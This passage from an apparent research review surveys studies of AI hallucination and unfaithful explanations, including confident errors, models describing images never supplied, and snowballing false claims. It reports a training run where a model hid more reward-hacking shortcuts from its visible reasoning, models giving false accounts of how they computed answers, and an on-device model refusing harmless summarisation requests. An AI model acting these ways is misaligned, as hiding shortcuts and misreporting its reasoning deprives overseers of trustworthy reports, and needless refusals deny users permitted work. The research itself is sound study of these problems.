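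Changing the introduction affected which questions a model got wrong more than how many. On TriviaQA, Gemma 2 9B missed about 4% of known questions under every style of introduction. But of the questions a model missed under either of two styles, it missed only 29% to 47% under both. Rewording a prompt may therefore fix one error and cause another.

To test whether the two groups of errors differ inside the model, Simhi and colleagues used *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it answers. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones and added the difference to the model's activations. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Most errors on known questions remained, but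 this is stronger evidence than a probe alone can give, because changing the activations changed the answers.

Models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on questions they could answer, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. If a model misses 10% of such questions and is highly certain in 30% of those errors, it will give a confident wrong answer to 3 in every 100.

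Simhi and colleagues tried several ways of making models abstain from these confident errors. Prompting worked worst. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, so an average over all errors would obscure this weakness. Probes did better, and the best one was trained on extra examples of confident errors, though it still missed some.

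### Post-training and confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that post-training makes confident errors much more common. They tested five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 22,000 factual questions before and after post-training. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer, and counted an answer as confident at 95% or above. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

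| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers wrong, before | Share of confident answers wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Before post-training, fewer than 5% of the answers the models gave with 95% confidence were wrong, as should be the case at that confidence level. After post-training, between 10% and 25% were wrong. The models also gave more correct answers with high confidence after post-training, but confident errors increased much faster.

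Some of the increase came from the chat format, the markers that a chatbot places around a user's message. Huang and colleagues removed this format from three post-trained models and gave them the same bare prompts that the original models had received. The post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model itself account for most of the increase, but their counts only partly support this. Removing the format eliminated about half of the extra confident errors in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The ratios are also rough, because the counts vary between experiments. The post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison and 924 in this one.

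Huang and colleagues point to a common post-training method, *direct preference optimization*, as an explanation. The method trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The loss that training minimises keeps falling as the gap between the two probabilities widens, however wide it already is. A model with no knowledge that separates the two answers can still lower the loss by becoming more certain. This could produce overconfidence even without scoring that rewards guessing.

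They tested the explanation by capping the gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass, it made 1,591 with the cap and 1,630 without. So the widening gap contributes to confident errors in prolonged training, but the experiment gives little evidence that it does in a single pass.

Post-training also weakened a common way of detecting guesses, which is to ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* does this by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread. It rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 78% of the time before post-training, but only 51% of the time afterward, which is about chance. When the researchers repeated the questions that had produced confident errors, 68% of those errors recurred as the identical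 false answer.

### Is there an internal warning?

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of an error before the answer appeared. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into a ranking of possible next words, as if that layer were the last. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, no word had a clear lead through the first 26. One word then took a large lead within about three layers. The pattern was the same for confident right answers and confident wrong ones, so the researchers found no early warning. The right answer ranked first in only about 4% of the confident errors and below fiftieth in more than a third.

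Remedies applied while the model was answering removed few confident errors. The most effective of the five tested removed 27 of LLaMA-3-8B's 324. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed 18, and the model kept only 65% of its right answers.

This seems to contradict Simhi and colleagues, whose probes did detect a warning sign. But that study used questions the model could answer, whereas many of the errors in the newer study probably came from missing knowledge. The methods also differ. The logit lens shows only which word ranks highest, while a probe can use any pattern in the activations. Huang and colleagues also trained probes, but to look for the right answer, and a model's activations could indicate that an answer is wrong without containing the right one. It is unclear how often this happens with confident errors, and Huang and colleagues report that the error detectors they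 tried also failed to identify them.

Both studies used small open models and short trivia answers. Training a probe for discharge summaries would require a collection of summaries in which someone had already found the errors.

### A false account of correct arithmetic

An internal signal can at best show that an answer is doubtful. To find out whether a model's explanation is true, researchers have to compare it with the computation it describes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

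The researchers used a method called *circuit tracing*, in which a second model approximately reproduces the original model's activations using parts called *features*. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others, and tested it by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" after they replaced the Texas features with California ones. This showed that the answer depended on the model's representation of Texas, whereas a probe could only have detected Texas in the activations.

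The researchers then traced how the model added 36 and 59. It used two routes at once, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the right answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school but not the one the researchers had traced.

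The reply is a coherent but false account of how the model added the numbers, and checking its arithmetic wouldn't expose this because every step is correct. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The same could happen when a model explains the cause of a faint, because it has seen many doctors' explanations to imitate. But a false account of the method doesn't mean the answer is wrong, and in this case the answer, 95, is correct.

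A model's explanation can also match its computation. In another test, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check, the model suggested disturbed vision and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. The trace showed active features for preeclampsia before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct disorder, so the stated reason had contributed to the original answer. Pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis in the trace, followed by blood pressure, which the model's short explanation didn't mention.

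These examples can't show how often explanations are false. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published their successes. The preeclampsia example was also a textbook case with a clear candidate diagnosis.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A simpler test works on many questions and needs no access to a model's activations. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, for example, Chua and Evans (2025) added a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the professor's opinion caused the switch but the model's reasoning argues for D only from the subject matter, the reasoning leaves out the cause of the answer.

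Models are more likely to leave out such hints when the hints are simple. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and found that they followed simple hints without acknowledging them at a rate well above the baseline. When the hints required a calculation, the rate was close to the baseline. This agreed with earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. A likely reason is that a model often has to write out a difficult calculation to do it, so the hint appears in the text.

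Clinical notes often contain simple hints. Suppose a nurse had written "probably low blood pressure" beside the record of the faint. A model could adopt that guess and then justify it by citing the patient's age and her new tablet. To the doctor, it would look as if the model had reached the nurse's conclusion independently.

The hint test detects only the one influence that the researchers planted. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still leave out other things that shaped the answer.

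### Training on the written reasoning

When a model's written reasoning shows it doing something wrong, training it not to write such things is an obvious but dangerous remedy, as a case at Google shows. The model in that case took shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly (*reward hacking*).

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of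 shortcuts itself rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones went from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The evidence comes from one small run that didn't contribute to any product, and taking a shortcut isn't the same as getting a fact wrong. But a developer who penalised a medical model for writing "I am guessing" could similarly end up with a model that guesses just as often but admits it less.

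### How reliable internal monitors are

Newer models also do more of their work without writing it down. Their written reasoning is becoming a less complete record, which makes tools that read activations directly more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

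Those tools have reached practical use, but their developers have lowered their ambitions. Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. It is still uncertain how well such monitors work. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effects and limits as poorly understood.

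*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a language model's activations into text. The researchers trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the tool could itself produce unsupported explanations. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped uncover cases where the model registered that it was being tested but didn't mention it in its output.

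Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it as it happens. But a model that wrongly recommends the standard dose of enoxaparin isn't reward hacking, so these probes may have nothing to detect. A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot also usually can't build its own probe, because it receives the model's text but not its activations.

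## Experiments that remove or falsify the evidence

Researchers normally need to know what the evidence shows to test for unsupported explanations. They can avoid this by providing no evidence, for example by asking a model about an X-ray without attaching one, or about a dental appliance that doesn't exist. Any confident description is then unsupported, and nobody has to judge whether it is true. Questions about invented things contain planted falsehoods, which Omar and colleagues also used in a trial of better prompts.

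### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images but attached no images. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from brain scans to licence plates. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers added no instructions and did not tell the models that the image was missing. GPT-5 then checked whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a *mirage*.

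The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction common in such tests, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Such instructions can improve accuracy when there is an image, but here the instruction falsely implied that the model had received one.

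Many of the answers were detailed. When asked to check an MRI scan for signs of a stroke, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large bright area on the left side of the brain and diagnosed an acute stroke. GPT-5 wrote a report of a normal chest X-ray in the format radiologists use. Gemini 3 Pro estimated the size of a crowd at 98 people. When given the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the textbook features of that tissue. These answers are unsupported explanations, and the longer ones are also coherent false accounts, because the invented findings agree with the diagnosis.

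Asadi and colleagues also looked at which diagnoses a model invents. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, repeating each request 200 times: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

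Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without the right image answers as if it had made one up from the question, so the wording of the request may have contributed to the result. The request said that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which makes "normal" a less natural reply. The researchers ran this test on only one model.

### Right answers without the image

A model given no image can invent one and still answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across tests and was highest on medical ones.

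These percentages make the models look more dependent on text than they are, because they include lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, which has only yes-or-no questions, a model that got 80% right with images and guessed at random without them would still keep 63% of its accuracy. Luck matters less on MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, where random guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 62% with them. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro on this test give 32% without images and 69% with them, so it kept less than half of its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average.

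The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions held out from its training, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model had learned which answers tend to go with which questions in this test, so a high score and a convincing explanation together are not enough to establish that a model used the image.

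Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three of the tests by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of the questions. With images, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions correctly, compared with 61.5% on the full test. But 15.4% is worse than random choice, which suggests that the method tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The drop therefore understates how much the model gets from images.

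### Guessing and assuming an image

GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with reasons than when it received the question without the image or any comment. This was true on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was lower with the added text in 23, higher in five and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model relies on obvious clues in the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the test when it answers as if there were an image. They didn't examine the model's activations, and they describe this explanation as inferential. The instruction to guess might instead reduce the model's effort or lead it to choose more cautious answers.

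Whatever the cause, developers who choose prompts by test scores would prefer the prompt that let the model assume an image, because it scored higher than the one that correctly told it the image was missing. Researchers who try to find questions that don't need the image by telling models to guess will also miss some of them.

### Repeats with other models

Other researchers have found similar rates with their own questions and models. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah (2026) tested 14 models on about 19,000 examples, some with unrelated or blank images, and reported mirage rates between 57% and 75%. Ahmed and colleagues found rates between 45% and 88% in ten models given blank or wrong images, and checked their automatic grader against 420 human judgments.

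Training can lower these rates a great deal. OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts and counted how often a model answered deceptively, for instance as if it had seen the chart. The rate was 87% for its o3 model and 9% for gpt-5-thinking, released in August 2025. OpenAI had trained the newer model on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

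The 9% is far below the rates in *Mirage*, which also tested GPT-5. The two studies used different questions and graders. OpenAI's test also closely resembled the model's training, which may have taught it to detect a missing chart but not a missing X-ray.

Later models did not improve steadily. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more willing than earlier models to answer when the image was missing. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict formats, such as "output only an integer", which leave no room to report a missing image. Software that requires a model to fill in a form could cause the same problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations and performed worse when information might be missing. Such a model might be less likely to ask for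 the kidney result on a ward.

### Questions about things that do not exist

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* tested the on-device model that Apple supplies to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The test used 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist. The right response was to decline or to challenge the premise, but Apple's model gave a confident invented answer to 69.1% of the questions. Three models of similar size did so less often: Gemma on 26.4%, Llama on 12.7% and Ministral on 7.3%.

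To check for false abstentions, the researchers added 150 answerable questions. Apple's model wrongly declined only 0.7% of these. But it refused 57 of 310 harmless requests to summarise a text, while the other three models refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models. An invented answer counted only if the model stated at least 80% confidence. Apple's model nearly always did, averaging 98.8% on factual questions, whether it was right or wrong. If another model invented an answer but stated 70% confidence, the answer would not be counted. The other models also ran on a hosted service, and only Apple's had to answer in a fixed structure. If strict formats discourage abstention, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2, the required format could explain part of the gap.

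Larger models also accept false premises, though less often than Apple's. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%. Anthropic had made this test harder than its earlier versions, so these figures don't show how the models compare with older ones.

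### Frequency and severity

An error rate doesn't show how many of the errors could harm somebody. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) examined this in orthodontics in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They asked five models without web search 100 questions. In 45 of the questions, the researchers had included something invented, such as a bracket system, a treatment protocol or a reference.

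The researchers sorted the unsupported content by how it might affect a clinician's work. Invented protocols, outdated clinical claims and wrong numbers counted as clinically consequential because they could change a patient's treatment. Descriptions of invented appliances would mainly waste time, and references that nobody can find would make an answer harder to check.

Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained something unsupported, but only 65 (13.0%) were clinically consequential. References account for most of the difference. In 78 answers, the only fault was a reference that the checking software had failed to look up. If these answers are not counted as unsupported, the overall rate falls to 74.2%.

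| Model | Answers with anything unsupported | Clinically consequential answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

The overall rate and the rate of serious errors put the models in almost the same order, with only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o changing places, although Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 percentage points on the overall rate to 6 on serious errors, but it grows in relative terms, from 1.4 times Claude's rate to 1.6 times for Llama. The numbers are too small to establish that any two models differ in serious errors. The overall rate greatly overstates how many answers could change treatment, but it may still indicate which models are safer.

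Of the answers to questions that contained something invented, 26.7% had clinically consequential errors, compared with 1.8% of answers to the other questions. Part of this difference comes from the scoring rules, because an answer could count as inventing a protocol only if the question contained an invention. Comparing only the 45 questions with inventions avoids this problem. Among these, 24.8% of answers had clinically consequential errors when the invention was a detail in a realistic clinical question, and 29.0% did when it was the subject of the question, so the models were not failing only on crude trick questions.

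The scoring software flagged 53 answers for numbers without a verifiable source. Allaf and Ozcan judged 36 of these answers acceptable and nine wrong, and could not decide on the other eight. Counting every unsourced number as an error would have greatly overstated how many were wrong.

Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity categories themselves, and no outside clinician rated the answers. The overall error rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the serious-error rate, depending on which of six definitions of a serious error they used. They also warn that their questions were a stress test and don't measure how often models make such errors in ordinary use.

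### Claims that go beyond the documents

In the hospital example, the model had the ward notes but added a cause that wasn't in them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested for this kind of error with a typical newsroom task. The researchers collected 300 documents about the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal documents. They asked five questions of ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them. Each tool answered from sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT didn't get the largest set because it could take only 100. One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

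Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement: 4 of 10 from ChatGPT, 6 of 15 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM. (The results section prints the fractions for ChatGPT and Gemini the other way round, but the methods and the error counts fit this version.)

The tools made up several quotations but rarely invented people or numbers. More often, they claimed more than a document supported. For example, they described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that, and they presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact. Dropping the attribution in a legal memo could likewise turn one side's allegation into an established fact. In one of the more serious errors, ChatGPT described a ban as a response to Chinese policy, which the cited document didn't mention. To catch these errors, a reader would have to find the passage and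 see who made the claim and how firmly, rather than just check names and dates.

More specific questions did not prevent the errors. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban, while a much more specific one asked how a named court decision and a named newspaper article were similar or different. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors on the more specific question with every set of documents, in all five of their answers. They made errors in five of their 20 answers to the other questions.

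This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of specificity, because each level had only one question and comparing two documents leaves more room for interpretation than listing arguments does. Hagar and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for the most specific question, which asked for testimony, data and page numbers. They conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. NotebookLM's lower error rate fits that conclusion, but it comes from only 15 answers about one topic.

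### Failed uploads and mixed-up files

Experiments that withhold an image measure how often a model invents a description of it. They don't measure how often images go missing in ordinary use, which also affects how many descriptions are invented. Suppose one upload in 200 fails and the model describes the missing image 60% of the time. Only 3 in every 1,000 requests would then get an invented description, but a hospital that handles 100,000 such requests a year would get 300 of them, and readers couldn't tell which ones from the text.

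The software around the model also affects how often it invents images. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the companies' chat apps reported a missing image more often than the same models did through programming interfaces (APIs). But when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1", the apps invented images about as often as the models did through the APIs. If a hospital's system indicates that a scan is attached but loses the file, the model receives the same kind of false cue.

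OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, looking for answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. That rate roughly halved between the two models, while the rate on the missing-chart test fell almost tenfold. The two measures aren't directly comparable because the monitor covers many kinds of deception, but the larger improvement came on a test that resembled the training. The monitor is also likely to miss invented findings when the model's reasoning shows no sign of the invention.

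In most real requests the model does receive the image, which makes it harder to tell whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone can't settle this, so it compares the model's answers with and without the image. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports a small exploratory test on real spine scans, in which some models appeared to guess from the words "low back pain" in the prompt and from labels left on the images. The test had only five questions, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

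Mixed-up files may be the hardest case. After Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer, the models no longer invented findings for blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved real images of the right kind, but not the ones the question was about. If a model receives another patient's chest X-ray, its description may be accurate for that image but wrong for the patient in question. A radiologist might not notice the mix-up either, unless the image contradicted the notes. The most direct check is to compare the name and date on the file with the patient's record.

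## Experiments on false accounts that hang together

When a model invents a finding on a missing X-ray, the diagnosis in its report usually fits the finding. Readers tend to take such agreement as a sign of truth. *Confabulation* cites the communication scholar Walter Fisher, who argued that people judge a story by whether it is consistent and whether it fits what they already believe. A false account can pass both tests, because a model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it, including any errors. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a mention of *The Lion King* makes the wrong answer, "Elton John", more likely.

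### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether models support a wrong answer with claims they would reject in another setting. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. All the numbers were prime, and none of the senators or routes existed, so a model that answered wrongly needed a specific false claim to back it up, such as a factorisation, which the researchers could check.

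Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and both justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 answered no. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims in this way and ChatGPT rejected 67%. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Zhang and colleagues added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which rejected 94%.

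They propose that a model can't test whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces its first word. That word is therefore close to a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

The error rates make the models look worse at these tasks than they were. The prime-number set contained only primes, so a model that habitually called numbers "not prime" would get every question wrong, even if it was right about numbers that aren't prime. The same habit could inflate the rate at which models recognized their own errors, because "not prime" and "not divisible by 13" are both negative answers. The flight questions avoid this problem, since the wrong answer was "yes" and the later rejection was "no". GPT-4 rejected 94% of its invented flights, so missing knowledge can't explain most of them.

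Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before they answered, and the error rate fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues point out that about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. But there were only 55 such answers out of 1,500, down from 1,086, so the added sentence removed nearly all of the snowballing on these questions.

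### Newer models and longer texts

A discharge summary makes one claim after another for several paragraphs, unlike an answer about prime numbers or flight lists. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing in longer factual answers from three families of open models, Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama. A Claude model with web search checked each claim. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. The ratio rose with model size.

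The paper's data show that bigger models make fewer errors, although its title suggests that they are less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest of these models to 29% in the largest. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which also fell, from about 80% to about 50%. However, the tendency of errors to come in runs grows with model size.

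Runs of errors don't prove that one error causes the next, because a model may have little information about one part of a topic. To test for causation, Chakrabarti used a stronger model's probabilities to adjust the weaker model's choice of words after a first fabrication, and later fabrications fell by 35% to 74%. The adjustment was designed to leave the average gap between the two models unchanged, but it may still have passed on some of the stronger model's information. The result is therefore only moderate evidence that the first error caused the later ones.

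Errors can also spread from one document to the next and become harder to detect. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes a financial analysis system in which four AI agents each worked from the previous agent's output. The researchers planted 346 errors at the first stage. Wrong figures fed into calculations, then prose, then conclusions that the last agent approved. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last, and 23.7% survived undetected. A family doctor's referral letter that draws on a false discharge summary would pass on the summary's errors in much the same way.

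Models trained to write long reasoning before they answer don't fix their answer in the first word. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with conventional ones on a children's puzzle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Changing only the numbers moved GPT-4 from almost always wrong to almost always right, and conventional models often gave plausible explanations for their wrong answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did clearly better, though their accuracy also varied with the numbers. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

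### Whether false text reads more like a story

*Confabulation* reports that false text is less clumsy than true text, so readers can't rely on clumsiness as a warning. The paper took replies from three collections of dialogues and scored each from 0 to 1 for *narrativity*, meaning how strongly a classifier trained on Reddit posts identified it as a story.

| Collection | Writers of the false replies | Average score, false | Average score, true |
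|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

False replies scored higher in all three, but the large differences come from collections that people wrote wholly or partly. For ChatGPT the difference is 0.017, about a tenth of the usual spread between replies. More story-like replies were also more coherent. This link was statistically significant across 65,287 replies, but narrativity accounted for almost none of the variation in coherence. These results provide little evidence that current models' false text is better storytelling than their true text, but they do suggest that readers can't expect it to be worse.

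### Asking the same question ten times

Consistency within a single answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct, so researchers have looked at whether separate answers agree. In *self-consistency* sampling, software runs the same question through a model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and keeps the most common answer. Many systems also use the share of samples that agree as a measure of confidence.

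Counting works for multiple-choice letters but not for sentences, which is why semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other. The simpler version of their measure is

SE = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of the samples in group i. Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten samples mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ. When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. That variation is a sign of guessing.

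Suppose software sends a model three questions about the woman in the invented hospital case, ten times each. The ward notes don't mention a bone scan.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| When was her last bone scan? | 2019 (3), 2021 (3), 2022 (2), 2023 (2) | 1.37 |
| How often should she inject enoxaparin? | Once a day (9), twice a day (1) | 0.33 |
| When did she start the new tablet? | Monday (10) | 0 |

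The method catches the invented scan dates. It rates the answer about enoxaparin as slightly doubtful, though that answer is right nine times out of ten. It gives the best possible score to the answer about the tablet, which is wrong every time because the patient never took it. A doctor with time to check only the two most doubtful answers would check those about the scan and the enoxaparin injections, and miss the error about the tablet.

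Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one 79% of the time (an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance). Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets arbitrary errors and doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nonetheless describes it as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", although such a gate would stop the scan dates and let the tablet story through.

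### Errors that repeat

This blind spot matters more if repeated errors are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 additional samples. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Other errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

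Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82–92% on scattered errors but only 36–54% on self-consistent ones. This follows largely from the definition, because when the samples behind an error all agree, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The other detectors didn't have this limitation, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors. Probes trained on the model's activations, the best of the methods tested, fell from 86–96% on scattered errors to 75–86%. Like the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found, self-consistent errors leave a weaker signal in the model's activations.

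Huang and colleagues found that when models gave answers with at least 95% confidence, agreement between samples was little better than chance at detecting errors. A measure of how the remaining probability was spread over other words did better on these answers, with an AUROC of 69% for Mistral-7B and 73% for Qwen3-8B. Chakrabarti found a related weakness in long answers, where semantic entropy was about 30% lower on fabrications that followed another fabrication than on the first in a run. The later fabrications were almost four times as numerous. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached only 60% on a newer set of questions, but that paper promotes a rival method.

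Larger commercial models have the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the results. Its majority answer was right in only 52% of these high-agreement cases, compared with 48% overall. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, particularly with step-by-step prompting. With that prompting, the smaller model was right in 72% of high-agreement cases, compared with 58% overall. A smaller check on three newer Claude models also found overconfidence in the most capable one.

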